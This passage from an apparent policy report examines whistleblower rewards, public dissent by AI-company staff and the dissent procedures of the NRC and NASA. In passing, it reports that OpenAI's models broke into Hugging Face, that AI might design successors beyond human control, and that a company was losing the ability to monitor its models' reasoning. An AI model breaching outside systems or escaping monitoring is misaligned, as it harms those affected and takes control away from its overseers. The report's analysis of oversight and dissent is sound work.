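A government could instead pay a fixed sum for a useful warning. The US State Department already offers rewards for information that helps prevent terrorist attacks, without needing to fine anybody first. A fixed sum would also give an employee no reason to delay her report.

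A reward would have to be large to work alone. The engineer would need a promised reward of $6 million to cover her expected loss if the chance of payment were 20%, or $2.4 million if it were 50%. Congress seems unlikely to approve payments that large to software engineers who are already rich by most people's standards. But if other rules protected nine tenths of her equity, $600,000 would be enough even at a 20% chance.

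Deciding who deserves the money is harder. Suppose the engineer reports the outdated test, the company runs a new one and the model passes. Her warning was right, but the model wasn't dangerous. A scheme that paid only for real dangers would pay her nothing, although nobody could have known the model was safe before she reported the problem. Paying for reports of missing tests or false safety records seems better, since an investigator can confirm either from documents. The scheme would have to exclude whoever caused the problem, or a team might leave a gap for a friend to report. It would also have to decide whether to pay people whose job is to find such gaps.

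The money for rewards could come from a levy on AI companies or from a fund that pools fines. The best current model for a fund is in the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, an export control bill that the US Senate passed on 20 May 2026. Fines from cases that began with or depended on a whistleblower would go into an Export Compliance Accountability Fund, which would pay for awards and the programme's costs. Once all outstanding awards had been paid, the fund could also support enforcement generally. At the end of each year, any remaining money not set aside for outstanding awards would go to the Treasury.

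Under the chips bill, each award still depends on a fine in the same case. An AI fund could instead use one company's fine to reward a warning about another company, even where the danger broke no law. It would then need to keep its surplus from year to year, which the bill doesn't allow. The fund would also start empty and, if it deterred violations, would slowly run out of money, so a levy would be more dependable, though less elegant.

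#### Making the loss smaller

Reducing what a whistleblower stands to lose may be cheaper. If a whistleblower who suffers retaliation has a chance *w* of winning in court and then recovers *k* times her loss, her expected loss falls from *qL* to *qL*(1 − *wk*). If the engineer has an even chance of winning and would recover what she lost, her expected loss halves to $600,000, and the penalty needed for an award to cover it falls from $20 million to $10 million. With the same chance of winning, her expected loss would be zero if the court awarded her double her lost equity, as Grassley's bill would do for lost pay.

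On these figures, a law that made employers repay twice the equity she lost would be worth as much to the engineer as a 30% share of a $20 million fine. This somewhat overstates the law's value, since she might wait years for a judgment and need money in the meantime. But if the law protects reports of danger as well as lawbreaking, she could win without the company having broken any AI rule. She would need to show only that her report was protected and that the company punished her for it.

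Ganz and Koch think existing case law already makes it likely that whistleblowers can recover lost equity, perhaps even as part of doubled back pay. AIWI says the case law on unvested equity, which an employee has been promised but hasn't yet earned, is unsettled. It also proposes that courts presume retaliation whenever an employer acts against a whistleblower within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can show otherwise. This would improve a whistleblower's chance of winning a retaliation case, although an employer could avoid the presumption by waiting until the 90 days had passed.

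Donors can help without a change in the law. AIWI offers defence grants to AI whistleblowers and a directory of lawyers, some of whom work for free. Its Third Opinion service lets insiders ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information. A grant of, say, $50,000 would not replace $3 million in equity, but the engineer could have it when she needs a lawyer, whereas an award might take five years. However, donors have limited money, and a company could portray the whistleblower as working for its critics.

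The guide by Ganz and Koch covers topics from visas to criminal penalties for managers who retaliate, but it doesn't recommend an award programme. They don't explain the omission, but it is notable because they work on AI whistleblowing.

#### Awards that already exist

Some AI staff can already qualify for an award. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* points to the SEC's award program, which covers companies that break securities law when they market their technology or seek investors. If the engineer's company told investors that it tests every new model for weapons risks, the old date on the test result may be evidence of fraud. The penalty could be far above SB 53's maximum, since leading AI companies raise billions of dollars at a time. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) notes that the SEC created a unit in February 2025 to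 pursue fraud involving emerging technologies, including AI.

This route may perversely give staff at more reckless companies less chance of an award, because a company that promises investors nothing about testing can't be accused of breaking such a promise.

The False Claims Act could apply if a company sold a model to the government and lied about safety tests that the contract required. National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* describes a pilot programme at the Justice Department's Criminal Division that covers illegal exports. Neither would help an engineer whose company sells an undertested model to the public and says nothing false about it.

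### Awards in the bills before Congress

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act appears to be the only AI-related bill before Congress that includes whistleblower awards. People who report breaches of export controls, such as smuggling advanced AI chips to China, would receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected. They would not have to be American citizens. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and would have to update the whistleblower at least every 90 days.

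The fines could be large enough to fund substantial rewards. Lawfare notes that several reported smuggling cases from 2024 each involved more than $100 million of chips. Export law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, so the maximum for a $100 million shipment would be $200 million, and an award could reach $60 million. Lawfare also notes that millions of chips had already gone to China by the time the chipmaker TSMC reported a breach to the authorities, after a warning from the research firm TechInsights. According to the *Issue Brief* from IAPS, an AI policy think tank, the programme should pay for itself through new penalties.

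Whistleblower awards suit chip smuggling for the same reasons they suit fraud. Smuggling breaks a clear law, leaves records and involves a sum of money on which to base a fine. A skipped safety test may have none of these features, so success against chip smuggling would be weak evidence that awards would work for dangerous models.

The bill has wide support but may not become law. A House committee approved its own version by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* page, and in June the Senate's version was pending in the House. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in December that leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three chip bills, not including the whistleblower bill, to the annual defence package.

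Bills on AI safety itself offer less. Grassley's bill includes no awards, which the National Whistleblower Center explains by saying that Congress typically creates them only when it sets standards for a whole industry, and it hasn't yet done so for AI. The FRONTIER Act would set such standards, so it is the natural place for an award programme. WLRN reports that the Act would also let the government impose civil or criminal penalties on companies that defied an order to suspend or restrict development. But neither WLRN's summary nor Saxena's mentions any payment to whistleblowers.

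If Congress added awards to an AI safety bill, it would need to change the wording used in the chips bill. Under that bill, people generally cannot receive awards for information they obtained through certain compliance or internal audit work. A similar exclusion could rule out the AI company staff who check safety tests, who are the most likely to notice that one is missing. The chips bill makes an exception where a report is necessary to stop "significant financial harm", but it has none for death or injury. Another exception applies once 120 days have passed since the whistleblower told a supervisor or a senior compliance officer, so an engineer who first raises a concern ten days before a model ships could not use it before the release.

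## Public disagreement by the staff of AI companies

Employees of AI companies can disagree with their company in public even if they can't count on a whistleblower award and their model ships within days. They don't need an agency, a fine or a new law. But they have to leave out most of what they know, and if they sign their names, their employer can identify whom to punish.

Staff of AI companies can disagree in public in four ways, with different risks. They can criticise company policies at the company's invitation, which is fairly safe if the company means it. They can criticise a company that tolerates criticism without inviting it, where critics usually keep their jobs but have no promise of protection. They can sign a joint letter, which spreads the risk over many people but has to use wording they all accept. Or they can speak as they leave, when the company can no longer dismiss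 them but they lose their access to information and their say in decisions.

No frontier AI company appears to have published a policy that invites staff to criticize it publicly, although the idea came up in the AI Lab Watch discussion of 2024. Staff have relied on joint letters, resignations and their employers' tolerance.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

The best-known request for such a policy is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter dated 4 June 2024. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and 11 others signed it, all but two of them current or former OpenAI employees. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have little duty to share it, so employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

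1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by interfering with financial benefits they have already earned.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns about risks with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which they can also raise these concerns with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
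4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted a limit on the fourth principle. Staff should be free to go public until an adequate anonymous process exists, and after that they should try the process first. The letter doesn't specify who decides whether a process is adequate, and a company and its critics may well disagree.

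Six of the 13 signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of an AI company who signed by name.

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline. It had already backed down over its non-disparagement clauses, and Anthropic renounced such clauses in severance agreements a month after the letter, according to the Future of Life Institute. Companies have been slower to accept the fourth principle. In July 2026 the institute scored them on whether they protect staff who responsibly go to the media when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Google got 10 out of 10 based on its own survey answers, OpenAI got 5, and Anthropic, Meta and xAI got 0.

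### What a policy inviting criticism would say

William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, illustrated its principles with an invented company, AICorp, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. In his good example, AICorp encourages employees once a month to post about how work on its safety system is going, "warts and all". They can share technical details of unfinished work to get comments from other researchers.

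In one of the bad examples, AICorp issues the same invitation but quietly reprimands anyone who posts something negative, so only positive posts appear and outsiders would notice little difference. In another, AICorp dismisses an employee for a research paper that criticises the AI industry using only public information. Employees can misuse the invitation too, as when Eve uses it to attack her manager over something unrelated to the systems she is building.

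A written policy would therefore have to define which topics it covers. It could include release decisions, security, the safety framework and the company's lobbying, and leave personal complaints to human resources. Lobbying belongs on the list because staff may know little about it until it is nearly over. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin complained that Anthropic had promoted a draft federal AI bill so privately that even insiders could hardly object, and urged its staff to speak up.

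The rules on confidential facts are harder to write. Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, which would help a rival copy a system, from confidential information, which can mean anything the company hasn't published. Suppose managers say in meetings that they don't care whether their model makes fair decisions. An employee who repeats this publicly reveals nothing about how the model works but may still break her confidentiality agreement.

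A workable policy might let staff share opinions and public facts freely, forbid them to disclose trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, and send everything else to a named reviewer. The reviewer would have two working days to object to particular facts, but not to opinions. The engineer could then make her general argument about old test results immediately. She would need the reviewer's consent to add that her own company was about to rely on an old result, and she probably wouldn't get it before the release.

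Staff would not need the press office's permission to give an opinion, but would say that they were speaking for themselves. The policy should also explain what changes when a company prepares to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2026. Securities rules restrict what a company can say at that time, and without clear guidance its lawyers might tell all staff to keep quiet.

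Protection from reprisal has to cover more than dismissal, because a manager can also give a critic a worse review, move her off a project or stop her from speaking at conferences. Before dismissing someone who criticised it within the past year, a company could have to give written reasons and let somebody outside her management chain check them. This would not protect a critic who had leaked trade secrets, but it would make a false accusation of leaking harder to sustain.

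Saunders also describes when it is fair for an employee to take a concern outside the company. In a hypothetical case, Eve reports a concern through AICorp's anonymous process, which promises a response within 30 days. When she gets no response, she talks to a reporter and shares as little confidential information as possible. It would be wrong for her to skip the process and post a rant containing trade secrets. A better rule would make the deadline depend on how soon the harm could occur.

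### When praise is informative

Saunders writes that praise from employees "rings hollow" if they can do nothing in public except praise. Some simple arithmetic shows why. Imagine 200 companies, half with a good safety culture and half with a bad one. Staff publicly praise the culture at 80% of the good companies and 30% of the bad ones. An outsider who hears praise is dealing with one of 80 good companies or one of 30 bad ones, so the chance that the company is good is 80 out of 110, or 73%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

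P(good | praise) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

Now suppose the bad companies forbid criticism and encourage praise, so that staff at 80% of them praise their employer too. Staff then praise 80 good companies and 80 bad ones, so a praised company has a 50% chance of being good, the same as before anyone spoke.

Outsiders usually don't know whether a company suppresses criticism. If half the companies with a bad safety culture do so and none with a good one do, staff praise comes from 80 good companies and 55 bad ones. Praise then raises the chance that a company has a good culture to only 59%. If a company could prove that its critics are safe, outsiders could rule out the bad companies that silence people. That would leave 80 good companies and 15 bad ones, raising the chance to 84%. A company with a good culture therefore has a selfish reason to let its staff criticise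 it.

It is hard to prove that employees can safely criticise their company in public, because the company could allow complaints about small matters and punish serious ones. The best evidence is probably an employee who criticised an important decision and still has a good job there a year later.

### Criticism at OpenAI in 2025

In October 2025, small nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI revealed that its lawyers had subpoenaed them. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that he was possibly risking his whole career by commenting, and added, "this doesn't seem great". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a normal part of its legal fight with Elon Musk and said the company wanted to know who was funding the groups.

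OpenAI does not appear to have changed course because of Achiam's post, but he kept his job. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatures on a staff letter from the following July, lists him as an OpenAI employee.

At about the same time, several OpenAI researchers publicly expressed unease about the company's new Sora app, which offered a feed of AI-generated videos. Altman replied that OpenAI needed money for its research and that it was also nice to make people smile, and the company went ahead with the app. In both cases senior people answered the criticism in public, which is more than many employers would do, but the decision did not change.

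### Two joint letters in 2026

Early in 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff then signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter urging limits on military AI. As quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, the signatories accused the government of trying to make each company fear that the others would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

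OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon soon afterwards. After criticism from staff and the public, it added more explicit limits on domestic surveillance. The letter may have contributed to that change, but it did not stop the companies from pursuing military work. In July the Future of Life Institute still counted OpenAI and Google among the companies actively seeking defence partnerships.

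The second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to "deliberately pace" progress in AI, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They worried most about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

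By akrolsmir's count, 1,134 people signed the letter on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among them. The letter was therefore mostly a disagreement with how governments and the industry as a whole were handling AI, and much less with the signatories' own employers. It is also weak evidence of whether staff feel free to criticise their company, because even a fearful employee can sign a letter that the boss has signed.

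Even so, 267 of the signatories (24%) did not give their names. Some may have feared their managers, and others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers.

The companies responded warmly. OpenAI said that the world might one day need to pace AI development and that it hoped to help develop the necessary tools, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI had already paused some training because of the Hugging Face breach, but on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. This was consistent with the letter, which had asked only for the means to slow down later.

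### Public resignations

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the "world is in peril". Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) called the letter cryptic and reported that Sharma left to write and to study poetry. That month Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT and explained why in The New York Times. OpenAI maintained that advertisements would not influence the chatbot's answers and went ahead with them. Neither resignation seems to have changed company policy.

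Jacob Coxon's resignation had a much larger effect. Coxon had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and had signed "Pacing the Frontier". On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving because both companies were "gambling with our lives". In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports his claim that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood the danger but were racing because they trusted no rival to act responsibly.

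Two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads work there on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but that the risk from present models was low. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, stressed that he was writing in a personal capacity. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. There seem to be no reports that Anthropic punished either of them, although the Future of Life Institute could find no written protection for its staff who go to the media.

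ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that neither company immediately answered the Associated Press. Their chief executives responded within days. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Altman told a staff meeting OpenAI would slow down if its rivals did. That Saturday, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Altman also promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to what employees have.

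Coxon doesn't deserve all the credit. OpenAI's chief scientist had called for voluntary slowdowns two days before the resignation, and the Hugging Face breach had already alarmed many staff. But more than 100 million people saw the posts, and the executives spoke out the same week, so Coxon probably influenced at least the timing. Coxon's warning was also harder to dismiss than Sharma's because it contained specific accusations and current employees confirmed it.

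Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, notes that critics have often dismissed predictions that AI could end the world as marketing, because they make the product seem powerful. This criticism is more plausible when the prediction comes from an executive than when it comes from someone who gives up a job to make it.

### Disputed dismissals

#### Timnit Gebru

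Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, helped write a paper in 2020 on the risks of large language models. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru said she would comply if Google met certain conditions, such as telling her who had reviewed the paper, and that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave.

Google replied to Gebru in December that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. It also objected to an email in which she had criticised its diversity efforts to colleagues. Gebru says that she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant work and was submitted too late for a proper review.

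More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for how Gebru's departure had made some staff doubt their place at Google. The company later changed how it handles research reviews and departures, but did not concede that it had fired her.

#### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its long-term safety team, in April 2024. Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo calling the company's security inadequate and shared it with board members after a serious security incident, and that OpenAI then gave him a warning. The official reason for his dismissal was leaking. He said the leak was a document on safety planning that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with many of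 his claims.

#### Three OpenAI researchers in October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been the company's technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced a post in which he said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its models are thinking.

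Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller account in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the working norms of the time. Balesni had been trying to arrange limits across companies on models that nobody can monitor. According to the letter, he had kept his managers informed, discussed the work with executives and board members, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it did not. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

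OpenAI answered the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said an investigation had found violations of clear rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It also said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors, and agreed that the industry should keep its models monitorable. The researchers had also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups, but OpenAI did not provide any in the statement.

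Wiblin found OpenAI's reasons for dismissing the three employees weak, and thought it suspicious that the reasons differed when all three were dismissed at the same time. He also cites later reporting by The Wall Street Journal that the dismissals resulted from a leak investigation, which fits OpenAI's account better. OpenAI has not said what the larger breach was, so outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair.

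No matter who is right, the dismissals could discourage other staff. Balesni, like Aschenbrenner, says he removed sensitive details before showing material to outside researchers. OpenAI employees who do the same now have to guess whether the company will treat it as collaboration or a leak. Written rules would help them, and an independent reviewer could confirm serious misconduct without publishing the details.

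### Should safety researchers take public positions?

In 2025, safety researchers argued online about public disagreement by AI company employees. The essay that started the debate urged employees who would prefer an international ban on building superintelligence to say so publicly. It argued that countries can't coordinate a halt if nobody knows how many experts want one. It also raised the concern that people who join a company to change it may slowly adapt to it instead, and that their silent presence may make the race look acceptable.

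A researcher at one large company replied that a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy senior managers, who might then see the whole safety team as troublemakers. The researcher thought that an internal memo would persuade more colleagues at less risk, and that a ban was politically unrealistic. Another participant worried that early calls for a pause would use up political will that might be more useful later, when there was better evidence of danger.

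Supporters of speaking out answered that politicians need to know what experts believe even if no ban follows. One former OpenAI employee recalled being afraid to speak publicly while working there, though in hindsight there had often been nothing concrete to fear. The cautious researcher did not expect companies to fire people for their opinions, but thought they would more likely stop approving interviews for anyone who kept embarrassing them.

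Part of the disagreement was about how many employees would speak out. The cautious researcher would have been shocked if more than 50 had publicly called for everyone to stop. "Pacing the Frontier" got more than 1,000 signatures in a day, but it was a much more modest request, and executives supported it. The researcher may therefore have been right about a strong statement but have underestimated how many people would sign a moderate one.

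The events of 2026 weaken the case for relying on influence inside the company, since staff can no longer assume that working quietly is safer. Hubinger and Marks spoke bluntly in public and apparently kept their positions, while Balesni worked through managers and board members and lost his. Three people at two companies are far too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI denies that Balesni's views were the reason.

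### Leaks, peer pressure and collective action

Even well-meaning critics can reveal too much. A post that explains how a model got around its safeguards could help somebody repeat the attack. Companies may also react to leaks by letting fewer staff see sensitive files, which would leave fewer people able to notice an outdated test. Saunders expects open discussion of small concerns to be healthier than a cover-up that becomes a bigger story. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether companies that permit criticism have fewer leaks.

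Colleagues can also pressure people to speak. The 2025 essay asked readers to praise staff who speak out and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who don't. One participant called this a threat, and another warned that it would push people into statements stronger than their real views. Signatures would then have the same problem as praise. If 80% of worried staff sign a letter and 30% of the others do, a signature is good evidence of worry. If social pressure makes 80% of the others sign too, a signature is no evidence of worry. A company or an outside group could check by asking the same question in an anonymous survey.

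These drawbacks seem smaller than the benefits when staff stick to opinions and public facts. The public and politicians learn what people close to the technology think, and employees at rival companies find out how many others agree with them. Public criticism has been less effective at changing particular decisions. In the cases described here, companies amended a contract, revised some procedures and promised to admit outside evaluators, but there is no clear example of staff stopping a release by criticising it in public.

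Staff might achieve more if they acted together. In September 2026, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that staff don't need a formal union, because US labour law protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions. The article counts safety staffing, audits and whistleblower protection among those conditions. Companies fear that agreeing with each other to slow down would be illegal, but the article argues that unions at different companies could make such an agreement with less antitrust risk.

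The legal protection generally excludes supervisors, so it may not cover the heads of safety teams, and it does not give anyone a right to publish trade secrets. Employees who strike over a danger unrelated to their working conditions could lose their protection against dismissal. They would then have to rely on being hard to replace, which gives a few dozen leading researchers far more power than an engineer who checks release files.

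## Formal dissent and protected reporting in nuclear regulation, spaceflight and aviation

A star researcher can get an answer from management by threatening to leave, but an engineer who checks release files may need a written procedure that obliges managers to reply to anyone who uses it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and NASA both have formal procedures in which staff record their disagreement with a decision and the organisation must give them a reasoned reply. American aviation also has a system through which pilots and others report honest mistakes to an agency that has no power to punish them.

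### Disagreeing with the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. An NRC employee who disagrees with a draft document can formally refuse to concur with it. If the employee disagrees with a position the agency has already adopted, they can file a differing professional opinion. NRC (2023), a directive from July of that year, sets out the procedure for filing one, although the agency has since changed the deadlines.

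Almost any employee or contractor of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may file a differing opinion on any technical, legal or policy position connected with the agency's mission. Allegations of misconduct and personal grievances go through other channels. On the form, the filer describes the agency's position, why they disagree, what could happen if the agency doesn't change it, and who would be qualified to judge. The NRC doesn't accept anonymous opinions under this procedure, but a manager can file on behalf of someone who wants to stay unnamed.

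If informal talks fail, a panel reviews the case. It normally has three members, including one chosen from a list the filer suggests. No member should have authority over the filer, and as far as possible none should have helped form the disputed position. The panel and the filer try to agree on a short written summary of the issues, which helps keep the panel from replacing the filer's question with an easier one. The panel should not consider the filer's motives or qualifications.

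The panel only advises. The head of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision and must explain it in writing. This is a weak point, because that person may have approved the document. An employee (but not a contractor) can appeal to the NRC's executive director for operations, its most senior official below the commissioners, or in some cases to the commissioners themselves. The decision on appeal is final, and the filer must carry out any work that follows from it.

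When a case closes, the filer can ask the NRC to publish the file, with or without the filer's name. Managers decide how much to release. The NRC also lists closed cases on an internal website, so colleagues can at least see that someone objected and how the case was resolved.

#### How often decisions change

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rarely use its procedure for filing differing professional opinions. They filed 28 opinions between 2004 and late 2014, and the agency decided 24 of them (NRC, 2014). The agency doesn't seem to publish how many led to a different decision. Seven of the nine filers who answered a survey said the process had added value to the final decision. But the NRC sent the survey only to the 12 filers who still worked there, which left out anyone who had quit in frustration.

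Panels do sometimes side with the filer. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* describes an employee who contested violations that NRC inspectors had recorded at the Cooper plant in Nebraska in 2017. The panel agreed that the agency lacked justification for them. (In this case the dissenter thought the regulator had been too strict.)

In another case, the NRC let the Palo Verde plant in Arizona keep running while one of its emergency diesel generators was broken. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* reports that the panel found too little documentation of why the staff considered 21 days without the generator acceptable. The criticism may have improved later approvals, but such reviews take months, so the 21-day permission would have expired long before the panel finished.

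Staff appeals can also go to the official who made the disputed decision. According to the Better Government Association's *Nuclear Regulator Downplays Safety Warnings*, NRC engineers spent two years studying backup valves at two Illinois plants and concluded that the operator, Exelon, had not done the tests needed to show that the valves would work. The agency ordered the tests. Exelon appealed directly to the executive director, who blocked the order in 2016, and the NRC later called the issue one of "minimal safety significance". He may have been right, but the executive director also hears most appeals from dissenting staff, so an engineer challenging his decision would have had little reason to expect an independent review.

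Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, reviewed the NRC's dissent procedures. The people interviewed broadly agreed that the agency would keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal hearing. That is a reasonable argument about fairness, but procedures that never changed a decision would do little for safety, and staff would presumably stop using them.

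#### What staff say about reprisal

The NRC forbids reprisal against employees who file dissents, but many expect it anyway. The agency's own study, released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found that only 45% of employees thought it safe to speak up at the NRC in 1998. By 2015 the figure was 77%, with no significant change since 2009. In the 2015 survey, about a third thought that using the dissent procedures harmed a career, and about half didn't know whether it did. About 15% would not use the procedures, and most of those feared the consequences.

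These are mostly the views of people who had never filed. The NRC also surveyed those who had, but blacked out the numbers before releasing the study because, it said, the groups were so small that people could be identified. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) printed the missing page, obtained from a confidential source. All respondents in 2016 reported a negative consequence, but there may have been only one. The percentages for 2013 imply nine respondents, the same number that gave the favourable answers the NRC published in 2014. They were probably the same nine people. If so, some of them thought the process was fair but still believed they had suffered for using it, for example by being left out of work activities.

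Lochbaum, a long-standing critic of the NRC, argued that the agency met its own definition of a "chilled work environment". The definition requires only that more than one person perceives a risk of reprisal, so most large employers would probably meet it too. The NRC's study found no conclusive evidence that reprisal was widespread. An earlier audit by the agency's inspector general found that several employees' performance ratings fell right after they refused to concur with a document, but it could not show that the refusal was the reason.

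#### From months to weeks

Until this year the NRC aimed to decide a differing opinion within 135 business days and an appeal within another 77, about ten months in total, but it often took longer. In March 2026 it cut the target for initial decisions to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Reviewers now work on nothing else until they finish, and a new screening tool ranks each case by its importance for safety. The agency averaged 7.5 business days in two trials, but both involved draft documents and neither was a differing professional opinion.

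Congress had told the NRC to make the effort it spent on a dissent proportionate to the dissent's importance for safety. Former NRC officials gave similar advice at a 2025 workshop, described in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025). Most of them had held senior posts. The list of their former jobs includes five commissioners and four executive directors but only one engineer, so their advice reflects the views of people who had to answer dissents more than those of people who filed them.

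Faster answers are still worth having, because a reply that comes after the event can't affect it. But ranking issues by importance is risky, because somebody has to do it before a panel has studied them, and a problem can look minor because nobody has examined it properly.

### What the NRC expects of nuclear plants

The NRC also expects companies that run nuclear plants to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which staff feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation, intimidation, harassment or discrimination. This policy is not binding, but a separate regulation forbids the companies from punishing workers for raising such concerns, and the NRC can fine companies that do.

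The strongest example of enforcement is the Millstone plant in Connecticut, where workers had faced retaliation for raising safety problems. In 1996, when all three reactors were already shut down, the NRC ordered the owner to bring in an independent organisation to oversee how it treated employees' concerns. The owner needed the NRC's approval to restart, so delays in regaining its employees' trust cost it money. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the third never did.

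The record on individual complaints is much worse. The Better Government Association's *Nobody Really Cares* counted 687 complaints of retaliation by nuclear plant workers from 2010 to 2016. The NRC investigated about a third of them and upheld none. Many may have been weak or hard to prove, but if each of the roughly 230 investigated complaints had even a 2% chance of being both true and provable, the chance of upholding none would have been about 1% (0.98²³⁰). A worker deciding whether to speak would probably learn more from that record than from the policy.

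### NASA before Challenger and Columbia

#### The night before Challenger

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by telephone not to launch Challenger the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. They recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C), the lowest at which a shuttle had flown.

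NASA's booster managers objected that the data did not prove the danger. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, in which a senior executive told the head of engineering to put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation without the engineers' agreement. Challenger launched at about 36°F (2°C) and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final launch decision had never heard of the engineers' objection.

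#### Requests for pictures of Columbia

A large piece of insulating foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's left wing during its launch in January 2003. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit and tried three times to get images. Managers did not pursue the images, partly because foam had hit shuttles before without disaster. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote a strong protest in an email but showed it only to colleagues. The foam had badly damaged the wing, and the shuttle broke up on its way home.

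The accident board observed that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. The Columbia engineers needed the pictures to prove the danger, but couldn't get them without proving it first. The hypothetical AI engineer with the outdated weapons test has the same problem.

### NASA's dissent procedure

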